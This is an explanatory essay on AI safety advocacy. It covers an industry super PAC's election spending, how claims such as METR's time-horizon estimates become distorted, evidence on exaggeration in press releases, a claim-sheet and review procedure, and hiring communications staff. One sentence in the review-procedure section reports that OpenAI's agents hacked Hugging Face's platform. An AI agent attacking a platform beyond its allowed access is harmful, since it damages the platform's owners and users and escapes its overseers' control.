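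The victory also cost Leading the Future money. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned $25 million donation after many of the company's employees objected, and another leading donor said he would not give again. In Florida, the group spent more than $2 million to help elect a governor who then endorsed state AI laws that its donors oppose.

The elections cannot show how much professional campaigners help, because Leading the Future and Public First both employed them. Public First spent nearly twice as much as its rival on Bores and still lost. Democrats also did well nearly everywhere, and a Republican consultant quoted in *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, by McHugh, Sutton and colleagues, named the war with Iran and its effects at home as top factors for voters. Some of Leading the Future's candidates would probably have lost whoever advised them.

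Election results also miss part of what Leading the Future wanted to achieve. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said Leading the Future was trying to frighten legislators away from regulating AI, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. If a legislator quietly drops an audit bill to avoid an $8 million attack, election results won't show it. The industry also has the easier task because it can stop a bill in either chamber or at the president's desk, while supporters have to win at every stage.

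The network's record suggests that skilful campaigning cannot easily rescue an unpopular goal. Its operatives had plenty of money and knew how to run campaigns, but they were defending an industry that voters increasingly disliked. AI safety groups start with more public sympathy. They need people who can recognise an attack and answer it quickly, but they don't have to copy their professional opponents' methods.

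Copying Leading the Future's tactics could do harm. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, the website of a campaign against the network, repeats allegations that the network secretly ran a social media account posing as a violent AI pessimist, funded a news site with invented reporters, and paid influencers to spread fear of China. QuitGPT is a committed opponent, and its website presents these claims as allegations. If similar accusations against a safety group were true, they would destroy the trust its researchers depend on.

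### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Several of these arguments rest on predictions that researchers could test, though few have tried.

| Disputed prediction | Who relies on it | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Softened demands cannot win strong laws | MIRI | Trace the strictest clauses in AI laws back to the groups that first proposed them, and compare what those groups had asked for |
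| Early advice from communicators makes goals easier to reach | Those who want specialists involved from the start | Record who chose each campaign's goal before the result is known |
| Winning on popular concerns helps to reduce catastrophic risk | McCoy and Sherman | See how legislators who ran against data centres vote on audits and incident reporting |
| Funded organising makes politicians discount public opinion | Leicht | Show legislative staff the same messages from voters, tell a random half who paid for the campaign, and compare their reactions |

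Votes in Congress in 2027 may provide evidence on McCoy and Sherman's prediction. If a member elected on the issue of data centres votes for audits, that would not prove that the campaign caused the vote. But repeated votes against audits by such members would be strong evidence against the side-road strategy.

Many of the other disagreements stem from a factual one about how soon superintelligence will arrive and how dangerous it will be. People who think it may arrive within a few years and will almost certainly kill everyone see little use in a modest law that leads to a better one later, while people who expect more time or a smaller danger have room to compromise and build alliances. The two groups may agree about how voters and senators behave and still choose different strategies. Communications specialists cannot resolve this dispute because it is about AI.

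MIRI defends its blunt tone mainly as the method most likely to succeed, though it can look like a moral principle. Good evidence that a gentler approach won stronger laws should therefore change MIRI's mind about tone. It would probably not change its mind about candour, because MIRI also wants to keep a reputation for saying what it believes. How much an advocate may leave unsaid in order to win is partly a question of values.

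One view is that people who have studied catastrophic risk should choose a campaign's goals, because they understand the danger best. Another is that everyone who will live with AI has a right to help choose, whether or not that makes the campaign more effective. Akshyae Singh, a co-founder of the Frame Fellowship who grew up in India, gave Transformer a version of the second view when he asked how people unlike him could know how he feels.

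People with different values will disagree about what counts as goal displacement. Someone who joined the movement only to prevent extinction would see a law that only protects children from chatbots as a diversion, while a parent in the same coalition would see it as the reason for joining. An organisation that recruits that parent should say beforehand which laws it will keep fighting for after the children's bill passes.

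## How can technical claims stay accurate in public campaigns?

People who disagree about what a campaign should ask for can still agree about what a test found. But a finding usually passes through a summary, a press release, a headline and perhaps a 30-second video before it reaches a voter. It can change at every step, even if nobody means to deceive.

### How claims go wrong

The easiest mistake is to leave out a claim's conditions. On 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a report on the pace of development at Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that, on well-specified tests, progress was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that METR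 thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) Yet her article has the heading "AI is now building AI twice as fast". People who read only the heading miss the range, the kind of test and the fact that METR studied one company, all of which Rodriguez includes in the text.

Campaigners can also turn a possibility into a prediction. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, said there was "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. A campaigner who wrote that an OpenAI director expects AI to kill millions by May would have invented both the expectation and the number. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.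 If a campaigner dropped "naively", she would seem to endorse an inference she had marked as crude.

Even exact quotations can mislead if someone selects only the worst cases. *Mother Jones* printed these remarks as examples of the most alarmed voices in AI safety, and said that most people who fear such disasters expect them in a few years, not a few months. A leaflet with only the quotations would leave readers thinking that these outliers spoke for the field. Numbers can mislead in the same way, as when a writer reports that Anthropic is moving "up to three times as fast". Scientists made a similar mistake in the nuclear winter papers by giving extreme scenarios a prominent place.

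Another mistake is to present a test result as ordinary behaviour. METR's best-known tests use self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, while OpenAI has published figures on its own researchers' daily work. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, OpenAI's agents, working without help, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring model training, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run the models. A campaign that quoted only one of these figures could make the agents look almost reliable or almost useless. OpenAI also warned that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved.

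Finally, a true statement can leave a false impression. The agents' daily running time per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days, so a campaign could accurately say that they now work 11 times as long. Most readers would take this to mean that the agents produce 11 times as much research. The figure measures only how long the agents ran, including any time spent on failed attempts.

### Where exaggeration enters

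Much of the exaggeration in health news starts in press releases, although journalists usually get the blame for exaggerated science news. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the peer-reviewed papers behind them and the 668 resulting news stories. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it gave more direct advice than the paper, made a correlation sound more like a cause, or went further in applying results from animals, cells or simulations to people.

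| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it, if the release did | News stories that contained it, if the release did not | Releases that got any coverage: exaggerated / not exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 59% / 52% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% | 57% / 50% |
| Animals, cells or simulations to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% | 50% / 43% |

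Sumner and colleagues summarise the last contrast in news stories as an odds ratio of 56, which is easy to misread. When a release exaggerated, 86% of stories did too, which is odds of about 6 to 1. When the release did not, 10% of stories exaggerated, which is odds of about 1 to 9. Dividing the first odds by the second gives a figure in the fifties, but 86% is only about nine times 10%. A press officer who wrote that exaggeration was "56 times as likely" would therefore be making a false claim, even though the odds ratio is correct.

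The study could not prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, because press officers and journalists may both be prone to overstate the same papers. But journalists rely heavily on press releases, so the releases are a reasonable explanation. Sumner and colleagues also point out that universities rarely issue a release without the scientists' approval, and therefore place most of the responsibility on the scientists. This means that an author's approval is not enough to keep a claim accurate.

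The study gives no good evidence that exaggerated press releases attract more news coverage, but it doesn't rule this out. Exaggerated releases were about seven percentage points more likely to get coverage in every row of the table. None of these differences was statistically significant, though the confidence intervals include gains of more than 20 points. Releases with caveats about cause and effect were covered at least as often as those without.

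*Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that the share of releases with overstated causal claims fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015. Press officers may have become more careful after an academic study of health news received wide publicity. However, the confidence intervals overlap (16% to 45% and 6% to 25%), and other things may have changed between the two years.

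Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested a remedy in a randomised trial. Nine British press offices sent them draft releases before publication, and the analysis covered 312 of these. The researchers randomly assigned each draft to one of four groups:

- In one group, they suggested changes to the headline and main claims so that these matched the evidence. A correlation could carry "may" or "is associated with", while an experiment could carry "causes".
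- In another, they inserted a sentence explaining whether the study could show cause and effect.
- Another group received both changes.
- The control group received only an irrelevant change, such as "drink" for "beverage".

The press offices could refuse any suggestion. Two researchers who did not know what had happened to each release then coded 2,257 news stories.

The randomised comparison found a small improvement. News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time in the groups that received suggestions about claims, and 52% of the time in the others. The stories' main claims and use of caveats did not differ significantly. One likely reason for the small effect is that most press offices were already careful. Even without suggestions about claims, 70% of the releases' headlines and 82% of their main claims matched the evidence.

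Adams and colleagues found much larger differences when they sorted the releases by their final wording. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time if the release's headline did, and 32% of the time if it did not. When a release contained an explicit statement about cause and effect, 20% of the stories did too, compared with under 1% otherwise. The releases in this analysis were not grouped at random, so those with careful wording may differ in other ways. Neither analysis found that careful wording reduced coverage.

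Journalists kept caution that was part of the claim itself 60% of the time, but only 20% of stories included a separate caveat. This suggests that campaigners who want a condition reported should put it in the same sentence as the main claim, because a later paragraph may never reach the public.

These results only partly apply to AI safety. Universities and advocacy groups both want attention, so they face similar temptations. But a health press officer can compare a release with a peer-reviewed paper, while an AI safety group may have only a company's blog post or a report with missing evidence. Mother Jones notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's study of its progress. A reviewer can check whether a video represents METR's conclusion correctly, but not whether the conclusion follows from the data. Campaigns also publish many videos themselves, so no journalist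 can catch a mistake before the audience sees it.

### Whether candour costs trust

Campaigners often worry that admitting uncertainty will make them less believable. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments on this question, with 5,780 participants in total. One took place on the BBC News website. Participants read facts and figures about subjects such as global warming and immigration, with or without a statement of uncertainty, which was given either as a numerical range or in words.

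People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than numbers. This suggests that "between 1.3 and 3 times as fast" would damage trust less than "there is some uncertainty about this figure", while also giving people more information.

The experiments dealt with facts that scientists or officials can measure, such as how much the world has warmed, so they support giving METR's range. They offer less guidance about a statement such as "there is a 10% chance of extinction", because experts disagree even about how to make the estimate.

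Researchers also fear that campaigning will damage their credibility. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues published an experiment in which 1,235 Americans each read one of six statements by a climate scientist. The statements ranged from plain information to support for a particular policy. The scientist's credibility was similarly high for five of them, including one that called for limits on carbon dioxide from power stations. It was lower only when he called for more nuclear power stations. Trust in climate scientists in general did not differ significantly between the groups.

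This result should reassure an AI researcher who wants to support independent audits. It is less reassuring for one who wants a worldwide halt, because the audience's view of the policy may matter, as it seems to have with nuclear power. The participants also read only one statement, while a real advocate builds a reputation over years. The scientist in the experiment was open about what he wanted, and the result gives no reason to think he could have exaggerated the evidence without losing credibility.

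### Exaggerating first and qualifying later

Some people in AI safety think this care about accuracy is why their side is losing the public argument. They propose a two-stage campaign. The first stage would use shocking, simple lines without caveats until ordinary people felt afraid and shutting down AI laboratories became a respectable idea. Experts would introduce probabilities and less frightening scenarios later, when people were ready to listen. Supporters cite Donald Trump's claim that Canada had been ripping off the United States for decades, which they think led even people who distrusted him to wonder whether it was true.

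Most people will give the subject only a few minutes, and a long list of qualifications can mislead them into thinking that a worried speaker is not worried. But a statement can be short without being exaggerated. "Companies are trying to build AI that is smarter than people, and they don't know how to make it safe" is brief and alarming, and many safety researchers could say it sincerely.

The plan depends on exaggeration attracting much more attention than a short, accurate statement. The press release studies do not show this, but they are a poor guide to TikTok, where anger can spread a video far beyond its maker's followers and exaggeration may have a larger advantage.

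The plan also depends on the qualifications reaching the people who heard the original claim, which seems unlikely. In the trial by Adams and colleagues, most news stories omitted a caveat that was in the same press release as the claim. If the caveat comes out a year later, campaigners have to reach the same audience again. Suppose 2 million people watch a frightening video and 200,000 watch the more careful sequel. If half of the sequel's viewers saw the original, 95% of the original audience will miss the qualifications.

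Those who do hear them may think the campaign is backing down. Its opponents will certainly say so, and the dispute over Alar shows that opponents can use one overstated alarm for years. This would be especially damaging for a campaign that had just won legislators' attention, because it would weaken its own case as they began to examine it.

Even a group that wants to halt AI development can ask its volunteers not to overstate their claims. PauseAI's *Communication Strategy* tells volunteers to use simple language and show that they are worried and angry. It also tells them to emphasise uncertainty, not to say that AI will take over or that human-level AI will arrive by a certain date, and not to spread rumours. These rules don't guarantee accuracy, since the same page recommends telling people that AI models are "digital brains" and that "we can't predict what they can do". A technical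 reviewer would probably object to both, because the comparison with brains is loose and researchers can roughly predict some abilities.

Nobody has tested the two-stage plan with messages about AI. Researchers could randomly assign people to see either an exaggerated video, followed by a correction a month later, or an accurate video of the same length. They could then compare the groups' support for a law, trust in the speaker and beliefs about the risk.

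### Teaching creators while caring about accuracy

Ronny Fernandez faced this problem in practice when he helped organise Plz Don't Kill Us, the July 2026 bootcamp for video creators. In *Why I'm Teaching TikTokers About Existential Risk*, written before the bootcamp began, he accepts that the participants' videos will be less careful on average than those of established safety groups. He describes people like himself as promoters of a moral panic, though he does not mean that the panic is unjustified. Because promoters of earlier panics were also confident, he thinks he has a special duty to be reasonable. After the attacks on Sam Altman's home in April, he spent eight hours considering whether to abandon the programme.

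Fernandez imagines plotting videos on a graph by their reach and the quality of their reasoning. The videos along the graph's outer edge could not gain more of one without losing some of the other. He thinks people can reasonably disagree about which point on this edge to aim for, but that neither extreme is sensible. He also distinguishes features that make people watch from features that make them believe. He is fairly comfortable with using a presenter's good looks to draw people to an argument, but not to make it more convincing.

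A campaign can check its material against this distinction. A joke or a strange costume can attract viewers without changing the claim. The health research also suggests that many press releases were not at the edge of Fernandez's graph, since they could probably have been more accurate with little or no loss of coverage. A safety group should look for such improvements before deciding how much accuracy to give up for reach.

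One objection to Fernandez's programme is that poor arguments may put off doubtful people, who judge a cause by the average argument they hear rather than the best one. He says the objection makes perfect sense, but that people should discount clever arguments against a simple good such as telling the public about a danger. This reply is weak, because whether bad videos put people off is a factual question that a survey could help to answer.

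How he handles a mistake depends on why it happened. He will not tolerate anyone who misleads an audience on purpose, even for a good cause. If creators get a simple fact wrong, he will tell them. If they were careless, he will explain, perhaps several times, how they could have checked, and will eventually renounce them if they continue. He expects most of the risk to come from errors on complicated questions, such as how machine learning works, and would judge these case by case.

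Fernandez offers these rules as his own, not the programme's. They may improve a creator's next video, but they don't help people who have already watched an earlier one, and they leave the most difficult decisions until after publication. Organisers can deal with many of these problems earlier by writing down what a finding shows before anyone turns it into a script.

### A claim sheet for METR's time horizon

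A claim sheet is a short agreed record of what a finding shows, the conditions that people must state with it, and the wordings that would be false. METR's time-horizon chart needs one. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that technology optimists have used the chart to argue that human-level AI is close, while people worried about safety have used it as evidence of approaching disaster, though it measures neither. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx, a METR staff member, as saying that people were "reading too much into the graph".

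METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks and records how long the successful ones take. It then gives an AI agent the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon (the value of *t* at which it succeeds half the time), and *b* measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *b* were 1, the model would succeed two-thirds of the time on tasks half as long as its horizon, and one-third of the time on tasks twice as long.

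On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, with an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours. It also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A claim sheet written that month might have looked like this:

| Entry | What the sheet records |
|---|---|
| Finding | METR estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. |
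| Source and date | METR's time-horizon page, 8 May 2026 |
| Success rate | 50%, as predicted by a curve; the model may nearly always succeed at some tasks and nearly always fail at others |
| Meaning of "hours" | The time a skilled person needs, starting with little knowledge of the project; the model's running time is different |
| Kind of task | Mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic marking |
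| Interval | Give METR's confidence interval with any single estimate; "at least 16 hours" sets no upper limit |
| Limits of the tests | METR's existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours |
| False wordings | "Works alone for 16 hours"; "can do any two-day job"; "twice the horizon means twice as capable" |
| Review date | Three months later, or as soon as METR changes the estimate, the method or the tasks |

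Some of these entries prevent subtle mistakes. METR says that GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people that long. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. "Half the time" is therefore an average over many tasks, not the chance of success on each one.

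The warning about capability comes from *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical study of 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Fithian found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Advancing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than advancing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

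The interval matters because the human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the differences between people could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning an estimate of 16 hours into about 7 or 37. The growth rate of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Campaigners can therefore be more confident about the trend than about a particular model's exact horizon.

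A campaign could accurately tell the public, "In May 2026, the research group METR roughly estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview would succeed at least half the time on self-contained computing tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. Tasks of that length were about the limit of what METR's tests could measure."

The position of "at least" changes the claim. The estimate means that the model's success rate on 16-hour tasks is 50% or higher. Writing that the model can do half of the tasks that take "at least 16 hours" would extend the claim to tasks that take months, and METR did not find that.

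An acceptable short version would be "METR's tests suggest that an AI model could do some computing tasks that would take a skilled person two working days." This leaves out the success rate, the interval and the limits of the tests, but it says nothing untrue. "Some" prevents people from thinking that the model is reliable, "computing tasks" specifies the type of work, and "would take a skilled person" shows whose time METR measured. A video using the short version should still link to the full one.

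A slightly shorter version, "AI can now do two days of a professional's work on its own", sounds like the same claim but is false. Professionals know their projects and colleagues, work on badly defined problems and often have to satisfy someone's judgement. METR explains that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could do eight hours of such work. It also reports that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the overall quality of the result than when it is marked automatically. The false version also leaves out the failures, and many listeners will imagine an AI system running for two days, although agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

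Sceptics can also make METR's chart sound worse than it is. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark-based forecasts suggest. This is a good reason not to use the chart to describe office work. But the title suggests that METR measured incorrectly, while Naam's main evidence is that other people applied its measurements to a different kind of work. A claim sheet should also rule out presenting this misuse as a measurement error.

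The sheet would have needed revision on 20 November, when METR published new evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR had added much longer tasks and some that depend more on judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The long sentence about Claude Mythos Preview remains true because it gives a date and describes the old tests in the past tense. A video that presented 16 hours as METR's current limit would now be out of date.

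### A review procedure

The person who writes the script or press release should begin the review by marking every factual claim and noting which claim sheet or original source supports it. News reports are useful for finding claims but not enough to confirm them. For example, the Russian article about OpenAI's agents says that Hugging Face's own agents hacked its platform in July. OpenAI's agents did it, so a campaign that copied the sentence would have blamed Hugging Face for an attack it suffered.

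A researcher who understands the subject then checks the marked claims. A researcher who worked on a finding can explain what the team did, but someone with no part in the work should also read anything important, because study authors approved many of the exaggerated health releases. A small group could swap reviews with another organisation. Reviewers need to see the final versions of the script, headline, thumbnail and caption. In the trial by Adams and colleagues, press offices accepted 60% of the suggested changes to main claims but only 41% of those to headlines.

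Researchers have trouble noticing when a sentence gives a false impression, because they already know what it is supposed to mean. For a major campaign, someone should show the draft to perhaps ten people from the intended audience and ask what they learned. For the METR example, the questions could be how often the model succeeded and whose hours METR counted. If four of the ten think the model ran for 16 hours, the wording needs to change even if every word is true. Ten people are too few to estimate how common a misunderstanding is, but enough to find a serious one.

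The technical reviewer should be able to veto a draft that makes a false statement, omits a condition that the sheet requires, or has given readers a false impression. The veto should not cover jokes, emotion, length or the choice of presenter. Reviewers who use it should give a reason and offer wording they could accept. If two reviewers disagree about the evidence, the campaign can attribute the claim to a named expert or leave it out.

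Attribution is also the best way to deal with evidence that outsiders cannot see. A campaign can fairly report that "METR judges that AI caused most of the speed-up at Anthropic." If it says only that "AI caused most of the speed-up," the public has to accept reasoning that Anthropic largely redacted. The sheet should record who holds the missing evidence and whether anyone independent has examined it.

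Checking claims takes time, and a campaign may have only an hour to respond to the news. Reviewers can approve a few sentences about each important finding in advance. Staff and creators may then use those sentences immediately, but new factual claims still need a check. If no reviewer is available, the speaker can say what is known, name the source and leave out the interpretation.

A correction should appear wherever the mistake appeared. If a false claim was made in a TikTok video, a note on the organisation's website will reach few of the people who saw it. The creator should replace or label the video, post the correction to the same account, and tell partners who have reused the clip. The organisation should also keep a dated public list of the old wording, the new wording and the reason for each change. METR keeps a similar log on its page, and in the entry for 3 March 2026 it admits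 a mistake in the analysis behind its measurements. The entry would be more useful if it also showed how much the numbers had changed.

Claims about fast-changing subjects go out of date sooner. Newsroom America reports that, on METR's original chart, the length of tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months. If that continued, a year-old figure would be an eighth of the current one. A statement about "today's best AI" should therefore expire after about three months, or earlier if a new model, a correction or a better test appears. Campaigns can use a statement about what a particular model did in May for much longer, as long as they include the date.

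When a claim expires, staff should stop using it in new material until someone rechecks it. They should also search for old videos and pages that still present it as current. A small organisation cannot update everything, so it could start with the items that attract the most viewers and anything it has sent to legislators.

Nobody has tested this whole procedure in an AI safety campaign. The nearest evidence is the trial of health press releases, in which outside suggestions made only a small measurable difference. A safety group could run a similar trial by sending a random half of its drafts through the full review and the rest through its usual checks. Independent researchers could then compare the two sets' errors and audience sizes to see whether the extra checking was worth the time.

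## How can a safety organisation recruit specialists and share decisions with them?

An organisation should settle what a communications specialist may decide before it recruits one. A specialist who learns of a technical reviewer's veto only when a script comes back with half its lines crossed out will probably resent it. What the specialist may decide depends partly on the kind of engagement, since someone who works two days a month cannot run a press office, and an agency with ten other clients is unlikely to spend much time questioning one client's goals.

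### Five ways to bring a specialist in

Nobody has compared the main arrangements in AI safety groups, so the ratings here are judgements.

| Arrangement | Cost | Speed | Independence | Influence on strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior employee who reports to the head | High and permanent | Slow to recruit, quick afterwards | Limited, because the leaders being criticised control the job | High, if the employee attends the meetings that set goals |
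| Outside agency | High while a campaign lasts | Quick, because it already has staff and press contacts | Moderate; it can refuse work but wants the contract renewed | Usually low, because clients tend to call it in late |
| Part-time adviser | Low | Quick to start, but with few hours | High, if the adviser has other income | Depends on whether leaders listen |
| Fellowship for creators | Moderate to high | Months to organise | High, if fellows control their content | Almost none |
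| Body serving the whole field | Low for each group that uses it | Slowest | High, if it has several funders and publishes everything | Indirect, through evidence that every group can use |

A senior employee can hear about a possible goal months before anyone announces it, when an objection is still easy to act on. The Center for AI Safety chose this arrangement when it appointed Rochelle Nadhiri, who had founded her own PR consultancy, according to O'Dwyer's *On the Move* (2026).

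An agency is most useful for a launch or a sudden rush of press interest. It can also help with research. Staff at the campaign agency Blue State, for example, worked on the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues. But an agency's involvement can attract press coverage. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* (2026) relays an investigation by the news site Pirate Wires into the publicity around Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Pirate Wires reported that the communications firm DEY. had worked with Coxon on media appearances, citing two people familiar with the matter and an email seeking to book an interview. Coxon replied "Not at all" when a Fox News host asked whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign.

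Neither Coxon nor DEY. immediately responded to Pirate Wires. Its report does not challenge his claims about AI. Agencies ordinarily help book interviews, and such help would not show that an agency had planned his resignation or written his post. But denying it gives critics a reason to suspect more. DEY. has also advised MIRI, so people could easily read a connection to MIRI into the story. A contract with an agency should state what the client will say about the agency if a reporter asks.

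An adviser with a career elsewhere is free to be blunt, as the video essayist CJ the X was when telling MIRI to give up control of the public argument. But the adviser also leaves afterwards, and leaders can easily forget the advice, so it helps if they agree to answer each recommendation in writing.

Fellowships provide reach and variety. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* describes a plan to pay 20 communicators for three months of full-time work on videos and podcasts. A fellow may learn a lot about what audiences misunderstand, but has no say in an organisation's goals unless the organisers arrange it.

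A group with four staff and no campaign planned probably needs a public relations adviser for a few days a month, while a group about to spend $500,000 on a public campaign needs a senior specialist with the authority to cancel it.

### A research body for the whole field

When safety groups test messages privately, several may pay for the same research, and they can't learn from each other's failures. In 2026 Ben Matthews, who co-founded a digital marketing agency for nonprofits, proposed an AI equivalent of Climate Outreach, the charity behind Britain Talks Climate. The new body would study the public, publish a free toolkit and train people whom different audiences already trust.

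Matthews combined two maps of the field, one with more than 340 organisations, and concluded that someone was doing each part of this work but no organisation did all of it. He thought the clearest gap was in training doctors, scientists, religious leaders and other trusted people to reach sceptical adults who were not looking for information about AI.

The gap is narrower for AI's present harms. In May 2026 the FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, published *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a brief with explanations, metaphors, issues and values that it had tested. A free toolkit, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), followed in August. It advises advocates to begin with the idea that everyone deserves fair treatment, then give examples that name the data a system uses, explain how inequality enters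 it, show who suffers and point to a better alternative. This approach works well for an algorithm that helps decide which families a child welfare agency investigates. It is much less suited to a warning about losing control of AI, where there may be no biased data set to name.

Such research is also slow. According to FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the tests began in December 2022, after an earlier round of interviews. The brief came out more than three years later, and most people first encountered capable chatbots in that time. A shared body for AI safety would have to publish results in stages or risk describing public views that have since changed.

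Matthews listed several weaknesses in his own proposal. Based on Social Change Lab's research on social movements, he expected the project to shift opinion by an amount between low single digits and low double digits, and such shifts may not change policy. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found in 2014 that economic elites dominate American policy, while a review by Burstein found that public opinion does matter, particularly on salient issues. The cheap version of the project needed help from the team behind an existing British survey, and the team had not yet agreed. Matthews also warned that he was an outsider who might have misread the field. One reader added that the proposal might rely too heavily on the comparison with Climate Outreach, because a body for AI could need a different audience, different governance and more care over its neutrality.

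The proposal became Common Signals, which asked donors for $58,000 to run a pilot in the United States. The plan has three phases over about six months:

- Designing a survey that sorts people by values, tests messages and asks whom they trust, at a cost of $14,000. The team would publish its plan of analysis in advance.
- Surveying about 2,000 adults and analysing the answers, for $30,000.
- Publishing the findings, the method and an outline of a toolkit, for $14,000.

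A minimum of $12,000 would pay for a smaller survey run by Matthews alone, and $85,000 would add a larger sample, a dedicated analyst and a British survey. About half of the main budget would cover Matthews's part-time pay and about a quarter the survey panel. He has never run a national survey organisation, so he would contract out the statistics. An advisory group would include people concerned with present harms as well as people concerned with existential risk. The funding page lists no bids.

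The sample is probably too small to show whether different messages work on different segments, which is the project's main question. Suppose there are seven segments, as in the British scheme, and the researchers randomly show each person one of four messages or none. Dividing 2,000 people among 35 groups leaves about 57 in each. By the usual rule of thumb for message tests, comparing two groups of 57 could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, which would be a very large effect for a short message. Detecting that a message works better on one segment than another would take even more people.

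Common Signals says that a "clean null result" would be worth publishing because it would correct the field's assumptions, but a study with groups of 57 could easily miss a useful difference, so a null result would correct very little. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations within each segment would take about 400 people per group, or 14,000 in all. At the roughly $7 per person that the budget implies, the panel alone would cost about $100,000. The pilot could more realistically test the messages on the whole sample, with 400 people per group, and use the segments to find out whom people trust.

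Neutrality is another difficulty. Common Signals would take no position and give its research to all sides, which could help it win the confidence of groups that distrust one another. But it expects better public understanding to build a mandate for AI governance, so it should tell users that it is neutral between two safety camps, not between supporters and opponents of regulation. AI companies could also use a free toolkit to plan their replies.

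Another option is a shared body that openly takes sides. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, for example, has more than 50 member organisations, and one of its co-founders also co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Its campaigns use messages meant to turn concern into action. An organisation like this can move faster because it does not have to satisfy people who disagree with its aims, but outsiders may find it harder to trust its findings.

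### What organisations look for and what they pay

In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said it wanted people with excellent communication skills who use only valid arguments and share its outlook. It found candidates with one or two of these qualities much more easily than candidates with all three.

Each added requirement shrinks the pool of applicants. If one applicant in ten had each of three qualities, and the qualities were unrelated, one in 100 would have the first two but only one in 1,000 would have all three. MIRI thought it important that its first few recruits meet every condition, but hoped that a larger team could hire good writers and teach them its view of AI risk. It had come to think that explaining the risk to a good, careful writer was easier than teaching great writing to someone who already agreed.

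MIRI's claim is plausible, though it is based on MIRI's own short experience of hiring. The former physicist at ControlAI learned to be a spokesperson within about a year, so some experts can learn communications work. An organisation that needs a writer within a month should still look for someone who can already write.

MIRI advertised several posts in December 2025, including analyst, staff writer and director of media outreach. FAR.AI, a nonprofit AI research institute, advertised two senior jobs. By that month, its notice for the deputy's job, *Senior Communications Manager*, was marked as filled.

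| Post | Date | Advertised pay | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most junior and senior communications staff, MIRI | December 2025 | $80,000–160,000 | Varies |
| "Stellar" candidates, MIRI | December 2025 | Much more; MIRI invited interest from anyone worth $500,000 a year | For example, a national media figure |
| Head of communications, FAR.AI | Undated; when it had just over 20 staff | $140,000–200,000 | At least eight years |
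| Senior communications manager, FAR.AI | Filled by December 2025 | $125,000–175,000 | At least five years |

Hiring a communications specialist costs more than the salary. FAR.AI planned to give its communications department more than $1 million a year, and expected the head to choose and manage outside firms as well as a team of two. A small group that spends its whole budget on an experienced person may have nothing left for that person's research or travel.

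Safety groups have to compete for communications specialists with the companies they criticise. Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had advertised jobs that involved shaping public accounts of responsible AI. One OpenAI listing sought someone who could simplify technical safety work without losing precision and explain the remaining uncertainties. A safety group would want the same person and may have to offer them more say over strategy.

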